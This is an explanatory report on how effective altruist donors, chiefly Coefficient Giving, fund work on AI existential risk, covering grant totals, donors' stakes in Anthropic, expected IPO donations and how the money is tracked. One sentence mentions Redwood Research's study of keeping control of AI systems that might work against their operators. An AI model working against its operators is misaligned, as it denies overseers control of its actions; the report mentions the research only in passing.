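# Effective altruist funding of work on AI existential risk, and its effect on the public debate about AI

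## What is effective altruism, and which of its donors pay for work on AI existential risk?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and time. It began with a focus on charity for the world's poorest people, and global health still gets much more of its money than AI does, according to Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Over the past decade, part of the movement has turned to the danger that advanced AI might pose to human survival, and a handful of donors with ties to EA now pay for much of the philanthropic work on that danger. Critics, including senior figures around President Trump, say this money has manufactured the public's fear of AI. Testing that charge first requires knowing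 who the donors are and what ties they have to the companies that build AI.

### From malaria nets to AI

Effective altruism is founded on an argument the philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. According to an AFP explainer in The Standard, he argued that anyone who thinks it right to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give money to save lives in foreign countries, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to set up GiveWell, one of the movement's institutions, which studies how much good a charity does rather than how little it spends on overheads. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started another, Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income.

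For someone who wants to do the most good per dollar, the choice of cause matters more than the choice of charity. Otis Reid runs global health work at Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in this field. He said in Forbes India that a mediocre malaria charity in sub-Saharan Africa will save more lives than the best charity working on an obscure disease in America. EA funders therefore compare causes first. Coefficient Giving (2025) uses three tests: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it attracts) and tractability (how much more money could achieve). Its example is lead poisoning, to which around a million deaths a year are attributable. Before 2024 philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it, less than 1% of the funding for tuberculosis or malaria. After the authorities in Bangladesh acted against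 lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

These tests can also be applied to causes other than poverty, and to people not yet born. Longtermism is the view that effects on future generations should weigh heavily in today's decisions, and it can greatly change the result of the first test. Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. It would save 8,000 lives in expectation if we count only the 8 billion people alive today, but about a million if we also count a trillion future people. One standard objection to this style of argument is that nearly all of the larger total comes from the assumed trillion, which nobody can check. Brian Berkey of the University of Pennsylvania told AFP that longtermism came to play a "very central role" in the movement as philosophers such as MacAskill turned to the future of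 humanity.

A donor can worry about AI without accepting longtermism, because if advanced AI might kill everyone within a few decades, the danger to the 8 billion people alive today is reason enough. When Coefficient Giving explained its interest in 2025, it instead emphasized neglectedness, arguing that competition leaves safety underfunded because companies collect the rewards of more capable AI at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people. It had started funding the field in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

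Tractability is the weak point. Forbes India reports that in global health, Coefficient Giving wants each dollar to create as much value as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. The organisation concedes that this kind of calculation is less informative about individual grants for catastrophic risks, where it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. Its example is bioterrorism, but the same surely applies to AI risk. Grantmakers therefore choose AI grants mostly by judgement, much as they would at any other foundation, rather than by the calculations that made EA's reputation.

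The rationalists, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, were worried about AI before EA was. Yudkowsky was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far cleverer than people might kill them all. The two movements share many members, according to AFP in The Standard. Not everyone in EA found the turn to AI natural. Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, joined more than a decade ago to work on global health and was at first sceptical of the focus on AI, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

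### What makes a risk existential

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The phrase is now used well outside academic philosophy. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, told prospective investors in its 2026 prospectus that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society", a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

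AI already does more ordinary kinds of harm. Hiring software can discriminate, automation can put people out of work, and fraudsters can clone a relative's voice. Researchers can count the victims of these harms, and a society can compensate them and change its rules. Extinction would happen once and leave nobody to learn from it, so there are no past cases to study, only arguments, experiments on current systems and the opinions of people who know the field. A reader who distrusts road safety campaigners can look up the accident figures. The lack of any such record for extinction is a large part of why the funding matters so much in this dispute.

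Funders commonly use "AI safety" as a wider term for research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It covers work on existential risk as well as work on catastrophes that would not be existential, such as an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people. Some money given for AI safety therefore pays for work that isn't aimed at preventing extinction.

### The donors

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are by far the largest effective altruist donors to work on AI existential risk. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the project-management software company Asana. Tuna, his wife, left a reporting job at the *Wall Street Journal* in 2011 to work on their philanthropy full-time. In late 2025 Forbes India put his personal fortune at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion already in Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and more in donor-advised funds (charitable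 accounts from which a donor recommends grants over time). They have said they want to give away the vast majority of their wealth. Most of their giving so far has gone to causes other than AI, with global health receiving the largest share.

Good Ventures never built a large grantmaking staff of its own, and Coefficient Giving does that work. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It adopted its present name on 18 November 2025. For most of its history it had operated mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), and outsiders took the two for the same organisation. When it changed its name, it was also seeking money from other donors, and it turned its internal programmes into funds that other wealthy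 donors can join. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, outside donors had given more than $300 million on its advice before the change, mostly for global health. Its AI grants therefore still came largely from the couple behind Good Ventures.

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped write Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 for $2.6 billion. Around 2008 he became convinced that advanced AI could endanger humanity. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports that he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute two years later, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. He makes grants mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which dates from 2019.

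Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, counts among these donors because of one gift. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute a very large holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose makers had sent him the tokens without his asking. The gift's value depends on when and how the tokens are valued.

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. His FTX Future Fund opened in 2022 with openly longtermist aims and ended the same year, when FTX collapsed. In 2024 a US court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

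Other money comes through intermediaries that are little known outside the field. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises wealthy clients on what to fund and also runs its own funds. Coefficient Giving supported it early on, so the two are not wholly separate influences, even where their money is separate. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, makes grants and for-profit investments. Its interests include the misuse of AI, cooperation between advanced AI systems and the welfare of those systems.

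### How a grant travels

According to Observer, Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures holds the money and pays it out, while Coefficient Giving does the research and recommends the grants. Tuna doesn't usually talk to grantees, but she and Berger take a weekly walk to discuss strategy and how fast they can distribute the funds.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, shows how such a grant is made. OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed something bigger. Its staff visited OpenAI's office, questioned the leadership, and consulted other AI laboratories and their own technical advisers. They then recommended $30 million in general support, or $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, *OpenAI general support*, 2017). Good Ventures lists the same $30 million in its own records, so anyone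 adding up totals from public lists can count a single payment twice.

Tallinn's fund instead invites applications, which a panel of recommenders rates. Software uses the ratings to suggest how to divide the money, and the funder makes the final decision. At Longview, an adviser recommends grants and the client usually provides the money. Donors can refuse in all of these arrangements, but the people who decide which proposals donors see have much of the practical influence.

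### Who counts as "EA-linked"

EA has no leader and no spokesperson, so to call a donor "EA-linked" is always a judgement. Bankman-Fried was a vocal champion of the movement. Tuna prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". Berger, whose organisation's founders were sympathetic to EA, says that the name "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he is not part of the movement. Yet he has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and nearly 30 of his employees registered for a single EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.)

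Critics tend to read this reticence as concealment. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, sorts Anthropic's newly rich staff into effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight" and the "EA-curious". He has a point that the connections are extensive. But if denying the label counts as hiding, no evidence could show that someone isn't an effective altruist. Relying on self-description has the opposite problem, because it would make the field's largest donors hard to classify.

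A more workable test is whether the donor or fund follows EA ideas or relies on EA institutions, whatever it calls itself. Moskovitz and Tuna clearly qualify, since they choose causes by the three tests and pay for EA organisations. Tallinn fits almost as well. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* repeats CNBC's reporting that he got to know Dario Amodei through the EA community. Buterin is the doubtful case. One gift to an institute concerned with extinction risk is weak evidence of allegiance to EA, and in the same weeks he gave other tokens to Covid relief in India. His gift was so large that any estimate of "EA money" depends considerably on whether it includes him.

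### Stakes in the companies, and a marriage

Several of these donors have also put money into AI companies. The OpenAI grant bought no shares, and Forbes India reports that neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in the company. The grant did give a board seat to Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's executive director, who was to oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and comparatively little from the money. At the end of its published account of the grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was unusually candid, and the relationships were a conflict of interest by any ordinary standard. From August 2017, Open Philanthropy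 generally stopped publishing such disclosures with its grants.

In 2021 the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million. Moskovitz also took part, probably as a personal investor. He told the *New York Times* that "Cari and I invested" (excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*), and Forbes also treats the investment as his own, although NDTV Profit reports that he invested through Open Philanthropy. He also served as a non-voting board observer. Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022, and Tallinn invested again.

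In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said that any large return would go back into philanthropy and that the move would "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes put the stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025, but that figure is now out of date. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and was worth around $1.1 trillion by the next day, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The *New York Times* valued the couple's former stake in the billions.

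The transfer addresses the suspicion that the couple stand to get richer personally from the shares, since they gave up the holding well before that surge in its price. They still have an interest in Anthropic's share price, because a rise means more money for the causes they support. Outsiders can't check much, because the couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz's public position is at odds with the investment. He told the *Times* that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier "should slow down and stop racing".

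Tallinn has kept his shares in Anthropic. He invested about $60 million through his company Metaplanet, and Forbes estimates that he now owns 1.15% of Anthropic, worth $15.6 billion at the offering price, according to CzechCrunch. His exact holding is not public, and he cannot yet sell because early shareholders must wait some months after a flotation. On these numbers, he has the largest known personal stake in an AI company of any donor described here. He has been open about the tension, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that a safety-focused company was a great thing to have, but that backing one was also a form of proliferation.

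Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, and now works at the company. Quiroz-Gutierrez values the holding of each Anthropic co-founder at about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though the pledges are not legally binding. Berger, who has led Coefficient Giving since 2023, says "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and its accounts so far show that its money has come overwhelmingly from Facebook wealth. That may change once many Anthropic employees become free to sell or give away most of their shares, from the spring of 2027. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, names Coefficient Giving as the organisation best placed to handle the donations that newly rich AI workers are likely to make.

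## How much money is it?

Coefficient Giving gives more for AI safety than all other EA-linked donors combined. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and as of September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In November the Associated Press reported a newer figure of more than $8 billion since 2014, but that covers every cause the organisation supports, from global health to animal rights.

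Coefficient Giving's AI totals are for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", where field-building means bringing people into the field through fellowships, courses and other means. The organisation doesn't say whether the totals include its grants for AI policy and governance. They probably leave out most of them, because the description doesn't mention policy and the 2025 grants on its public pages for AI and general catastrophic risks add up to about $400 million. That is more than $351 million, even though the pages omit some grants (and a few of those listed may concern dangers other than AI). But one of the organisation's own examples of its growing AI work is $68 million for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and studies its economic effects, and that is hardly technical safety research. If the totals do exclude policy grants, the true total for AI is higher.

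The "$1 billion in 2026" is also a total of commitments, some of which will be spent over several years, so it is more than the amount already being spent. The Epoch AI grant runs for three years. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their operators, is to get more than $70 million over two. Together the two grants add about $138 million to the 2026 total, but if the recipients spend the money evenly, they will spend at most about $58 million of it in any one year.

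### From the first grants to the FTX collapse

The early sums were small. Forbes India's *Change agents* recounts that Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute around 2015. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that everyone working on AI safety spent about $9 million in total in 2017. That figure can't include Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, because one year's instalment was $10 million. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put EA spending on AI safety at about $40 million for 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord, who had helped found Giving What We Can, gave a range of $10–50 million for 2020 in his book *The Precipice*. Such a wide range suggests that even people at the centre of the movement knew the total only roughly.

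In 2021, two donors gave cryptocurrency to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since long before the current boom. An anonymous donor gave $15.6 million and Vitalik Buterin gave $4 million. Buterin's gift makes him look a little more committed to this cause than the tokens he sent to the Future of Life Institute would on their own.

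Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. By June it had given about $20 million to AI safety projects, and its listed grants up to August total about $32 million. One grant of $5 million went to the nonprofit Ought to build Elicit, a research assistant. Another, of $250,000, supported a survey that asked when AI would outperform people. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and many recipients had to return money they had received in the previous three months. Some earlier promises may also never have been paid, so $32 million could be too high. Even so, on these numbers the fund supplied more than a quarter of what the four main EA funds gave to AI safety that year. People who had left jobs to start organisations because of the new money then had to compete for roughly the amount that had been available before the fund opened.

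| Year | Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | $1 million | One gift from Moskovitz and Tuna | Forbes India |
| 2017 | About $9 million | AI safety spending by everyone, apparently without the OpenAI grant | Centre for Effective Altruism estimate |
| 2019 | About $40 million | EA spending on AI safety worldwide | 80,000 Hours estimate from Open Philanthropy's grant list |
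| 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending on reducing AI risk | Toby Ord's estimate |
| 2022 | About $117 million | Open Philanthropy $73 million, FTX Future Fund $32 million, Survival and Flourishing Fund $7 million, Long-Term Future Fund $5 million | Sum of estimates from public grant lists |
| 2023 | About $13 million | First grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund only | Public grant list |
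| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving only: technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | As for 2024 | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | As for 2024 | Coefficient Giving, forecast in September |

These numbers can't be read as one continuous series, because what they cover changes several times. The trend is least clear in the years just after FTX collapsed. After inflation, longtermist grants in the public databases were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, but that category includes pandemics and other catastrophes, and AI seems to have taken a growing share of it. Tallinn's fund gave nearly twice as much in its first round of 2023 as in all of 2022. Open Philanthropy appears to have more than doubled its giving between 2022 and 2024, from $73 million to $168 million, though part of that difference must come from grants that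 its public list left out. Longtermist giving as a whole can fairly be described as flat in these years, but funding for AI work probably grew.

Funding has clearly risen since 2024, and the timing matters for the charge that this money manufactured public fear. Open Philanthropy's public list shows about $307 million for AI safety from its beginnings to 2023, or 12% of everything it had given. Under its new name, the organisation committed more than that in August 2026 alone. Most of the money therefore came too late to have caused what people thought about AI before 2025. Critics can fairly answer that early money has more effect per dollar, since a few million dollars can create an organisation, and the totals don't measure how much influence those first grants had.

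### The other donors

Besides Longview, Macroscopic and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, several smaller funds make grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023. Manifund is an open platform where individual "regrantors" decide where other people's money goes. The Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, most of them small, for a total of just under $35 million. It is now closing, and a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million in seed money is replacing it. Lightcone Commons started in 2026 with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others.

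The amounts below come from the funders' own statements and grant lists as of summer 2026. Coefficient Giving's row also uses its September totals.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million (about $400 million on its public grant pages) | Over $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million | **Extrapolation:** first half of the year, doubled |
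| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million | About $100 million | Plan stated in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million | About $30 million | Middle of a planned $20–40 million |
| AISTOF | About $10 million (a third of what it raised over three years) | No separate estimate | None |
| Manifund | About $6 million | About $6 million | **Extrapolation:** first half of the year, doubled |
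| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3 million (rough guess, no recent accounts) | No separate estimate | Closing |
| Lightcone Commons | Nothing | About $20 million | Expected giving in its first year |

EA-linked donors gave roughly half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025. The total is $495 million (351 + 60 + 30 + 35 + 10 + 6 + 3), or $544 million using the larger figure from Coefficient Giving's public pages. Coefficient Giving's share was between 71% and 74%.

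Some of that money is counted twice. For example, AISTOF makes grants through Manifund, and Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022. But even if all the money from the three smallest funds were already counted in other rows, the total would fall by only $19 million. About $5 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to biosecurity and other causes. Neither issue changes the total much, and the critics are right that the money is highly concentrated. One organisation, spending mainly one couple's fortune, supplied about 70% of it.

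The table is also missing some donors. One is Astralis Foundation, which offered around $10 million in autumn 2026 for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, in a call for proposals it ran with Macroscopic (Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026)). The table also leaves out gifts from individuals and whatever the Future of Life Institute spends from Buterin's tokens. The OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences fund AI safety too, but neither meets the test for an EA-linked donor.

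Expected funding for 2026 is about $1.5 billion, two-thirds of it from Coefficient Giving. This figure is much less certain than the one for 2025. Longview's published running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, which means Longview moved $177 million in six months, nearly three times as much as in all of 2025. Doubling that to about $350 million for the full year assumes that the second half will match the first, but a few very large clients could easily have made the first half unusual.

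### Why giving rose

The first reason Coefficient Giving gives is that time may be short. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking writes that many experts now think transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on a vast scale, could arrive within a few years. The same grantmaker also expects it sooner than before, because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, the spread of AI agents that write software, the revenues of AI companies and daily use of the tools. On this reasoning, a grant that takes ten years to produce results may be too late. Coefficient Giving has set up a team to work out what it should do if powerful AI arrives within a few years.

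Coefficient Giving also expects other donors to follow. Organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use a large increase in funding well, so it wants to spend more now on building up its grantees. If the later money never comes, more organisations will be looking for support that doesn't exist. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it doesn't know how much will come, or when.

The fortunes behind the grants have also grown. When Coefficient Giving renewed its support for global health in December 2025, GiveWell said one reason was an increase in Good Ventures' available assets. Moskovitz has confirmed that he and Tuna are "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories", as quoted in a forum discussion that Dalva started. But a larger fortune doesn't always mean larger grants. Tallinn had an estimated $900 million in 2023, and his Anthropic shares alone were worth many times that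 when the company went public. Yet his Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give about as much in 2026 as in 2025. He can't sell those shares yet, and some of his giving now goes through Lightcone Commons.

Coefficient Giving now approves grants faster. A typical grant needs active approval from just one person besides the main investigator. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman proposed an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, the organisation approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The drawback of the faster process is that fewer people have a chance to object to a bad idea. Coefficient Giving says staff time remains its main constraint, so without the faster process it probably could not have moved so much money, however alarmed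 or rich its backers were.

It is hard to say how much of the rise each reason explains, since nearly all the evidence is the organisation's own account. But its giving to global health also rose steeply that year, and fear of AI can't be the main cause of extra spending on vaccines and malaria nets. Larger fortunes and the expected new donors could explain both increases.

### AI beside global health

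In October 2023, Coefficient Giving promised GiveWell's recommended charities $300 million over three years, or about $100 million a year. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) added $175 million for 2026. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving raised that to $1 billion, a one-off increase explained in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). To spend that much, it halved the benefit it requires from each dollar of global health grants, from the equivalent of $2,000 to $1,000. A health programme meets the new standard if it saves a year of healthy life for every $100 spent.

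AI is also a secondary factor in Coefficient Giving's reasoning. The organisation argues that transformative AI, if it arrives and goes well, could make the whole world so much richer that poor countries will need less charity. Money for global health would then do more good now than later. Dalva thinks the organisation has made a mistake, and expects donations to AI, biosecurity and several other causes to achieve far more over ten years than donations to global health.

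In 2026 the two causes are about level, with roughly $1 billion each. Berger puts the organisation's total giving this year at $2 billion, about half of it for GiveWell's charities, according to The Next Web. But $1 billion for GiveWell's charities and more than $1 billion for AI already exceed that total, without counting the $150 million or more for biosecurity, the farm animal grants and the other global health programmes. Berger may have rounded down, or he may have counted payments where his colleagues counted commitments.

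AI's share has still grown, from about 12% of everything Open Philanthropy had given by 2023 to roughly a third of its giving in 2025 and close to half in 2026. The couple has given more to global health in total, and global health has other donors too. GiveWell (2026) committed $418 million in 2025 and expected its grants to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, supported by a larger commitment from Coefficient Giving. Grants on this scale for vaccines, bed nets and vitamin A make it unlikely that effective altruism is a front for AI alarm, as critics sometimes claim.

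### The expected money from AI companies

The next donors may be richer than all the current ones combined. Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 gave a market price to shares that its founders and staff had already promised to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) divides the promises into three parts. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Employees have pledged shares worth roughly $23 billion at $95 a share. The company matches pledges from longer-serving staff three to one and those from newer staff one to one, which would add about $53 billion at the same price. At the closing price on 23 November, the fund, the employee pledges and the company's match together came to about $144 billion. That total excludes the seven founders' pledges, which were worth $112 billion at the offering price.

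Little of this can reach AI safety groups soon. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares before spring 2027, and the founders must wait up to a year for most of theirs. According to Anthropic's filing, the founders can also revoke their pledges. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement, so charities may not receive the money until years after the tax-deductible gift.

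Much of it may not go to AI safety. The first commitment from the company's own Public Benefit Fund was $200 million to study the effect of AI on workers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The employees' gifts are closer to EA. Staff and institutions told TechCrunch that the money would probably go to effective altruist and AI safety organisations. But some of it could go to wild animals, as Woo points out in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*. Transformer noted in March that employees could also spend the money on luxuries such as superyachts instead of charitable causes such as bed nets.

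Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, produced the estimate that most people in the field now use. She added up the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees, and got about $370 billion. If the holders paid out 10% a year, charities of every kind would receive about $37 billion annually. The Next Web notes that Berger's figure of $40 billion a year comes from essentially the same model, and his own organisation stands to gain more from these donations than almost anyone. Ransohoff thinks the annual figure could approach $100 billion if share prices double and donors pay out faster, but it could also fall just as sharply.

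*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a mid-2026 model, gives a central estimate of about $6.8 billion a year for AI safety alone, more than four times what EA-linked donors were expected to give in 2026. It counts only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, and assumes that much of both becomes available in 2028. In its most optimistic case, the OpenAI Foundation supplies about 57% of the money. If that happened, the field would be far larger and less dependent on EA-linked donors, but more dependent on the companies whose products it is supposed to examine.

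A stock market crash could undo much of this. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asked about five people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One said that Anthropic's own chatbot had answered 10% and that they would have guessed higher, but this was a hunch with no model behind it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. If so, the older donors could not be relied on to replace the new donors' money after a crash.

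People in the field disagree about how much such a crash would matter. One of Chen's respondents suggested that money for safety would then be worth much less, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. The Next Web argues instead that budgets for checking AI systems would shrink just as the case for checking them became stronger. Multi-year grants would partly protect organisations that already have them, provided the donors could still pay, which FTX could not in 2022.

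## How is the money tracked, and why do the published totals disagree?

No public body keeps a register of grants for AI safety, so anyone who wants a total has to build it from records that funders, charities and volunteers keep for other purposes. Published totals for the money already given range from $500 million to $5.9 billion. They differ mainly because they include different things, rather than because of arithmetic errors.

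### What the funders publish

Coefficient Giving's grant databases are the best public record of this money. Each entry in the older version, which Open Philanthropy ran, lists the recipient, amount, date and "focus area". For example, one entry records $1,557,000 to Timaeus, a research group, for operating expenses under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Today each of the organisation's funds has its own database.

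Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains the gaps. The databases hold "the vast majority" of grants, and new entries usually appear within a few months, or later if the recipient wants to announce the grant itself. Some entries combine several similar grants. In rare cases the organisation leaves a grant out because publicity could endanger the recipient or make its work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. This policy is reasonable, but it may hide some of the political work that critics most want to see. Until mid-2025 the organisation also wrote a short page on most grants, but readers often have to guess the purpose of newer grants from their titles.

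The databases also leave out most of the money that donors other than Good Ventures give on Open Philanthropy's advice. Berger (2025) warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the public list gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" for this reason. These donors supplied about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024.

Smaller funders vary in how much they disclose. *EA Funds has a public grants database* announced a list with the fund, recipient, payout and a summary of each project, but only for public grants. EA Funds includes the Long-Term Future Fund, which by summer 2026 had posted no grant updates since early 2024, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a volunteer digest. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is more informative because it names both the project and the charity that receives the money, and the two often differ.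 His $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum goes to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. His $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund goes to the US arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund then makes its own grants, so adding them to Tallinn's counts the same money twice.

### Tax returns, and where the trail stops

US private foundations such as Good Ventures file an annual return, Form 990-PF. It lists grants paid during the year separately from those approved for later payment, so it is the best check on how much a foundation has paid out. Public charities such as the Future of Life Institute file Form 990, which lists their larger grants to US organisations. The public version normally omits donors' names. With an extension, either form can be filed more than ten months after the financial year ends, so many returns for 2026, by far the biggest year for AI grants, won't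 be available until late 2027.

Some of the money can't be traced through such returns. Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company when it became independent, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk. Such companies have no general duty to disclose their grants, so publishing the databases is largely voluntary. Funders outside the US, such as Macroscopic Ventures in Switzerland, don't file these returns.

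Donor-advised funds are even harder to follow. The charity that runs such a fund reports all its donors' grants in one list and doesn't say who recommended which. *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on the funder-information site Kindora, shows that the institute gave $10 million in 2025 to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of such funds. If that money went into a donor-advised fund, no tax return will connect the institute to the organisations that eventually receive it.

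### Volunteers' counts and critics' maps

Volunteers on the EA Forum and LessWrong, the main discussion sites of the EA and rationalist movements, have done much of the adding up. They download the public lists, pick out the AI grants and try to remove money that one fund passed to another. They usually show their calculations and label their guesses, and readers correct them. In 2025 one volunteer concluded from the public lists that EA grantmaking had fallen steadily since the FTX collapse. Readers replied that GiveWell expected to give about $155 million more than the volunteer had estimated, and that Open Philanthropy's list might be missing as much as half of its spending on catastrophic risks that year. The volunteer added more data and withdrew the conclusion.

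Older grants are easier to count. The Donations List Website covers $72.8 billion in donations by more than 75 donors between 1969 and 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy had given less than $3 billion by then, so nearly all of that sum came from other donors, and the site doesn't cover the surge that followed. A newer site, *EA Grants Database*, charts totals by year but leaves out grants that funders keep private.

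Critics have also mapped this money. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has documented hundreds of groups that favour strictly regulating or halting advanced AI. Fortune (2025) reports that she traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Her map shows more clearly than a list of grants that organisations with different names and websites can depend on the same few people. Maps are much less useful for showing amounts, because a line between a donor and a think tank looks the same whether the donor provides 2% of the budget or 90%.

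### Two figures for 2024

Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* repeats a volunteer count of $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2024. Open Philanthropy's own figure is $168 million. The $104 million difference has four plausible explanations, which can be tested one at a time.

Multi-year grants explain almost none of the gap between the public list and Coefficient Giving's own total, because both count commitments and so normally record a whole grant in the year it is awarded. Coefficient Giving's three-year grant of $28.7 million to FAR.AI, for example, would normally appear in each as $28.7 million in one year rather than about $9.6 million a year. Similarly, the volunteer's chart counts all of an $11 million grant to a Berkeley research centre in 2021, although the grant was meant to last five years. Multi-year grants do create a gap between either figure and the payments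 on a tax return.

Late publication explains more of the gap. The volunteer updated the count in January 2025, when some grants from the previous autumn had probably not yet appeared. If grants were spread evenly over the year and the list was missing the last three months, the full count would have been about $85 million, and late publication would account for $21 million of the gap. It could account for the whole gap only if the list was missing more than seven months of grants.

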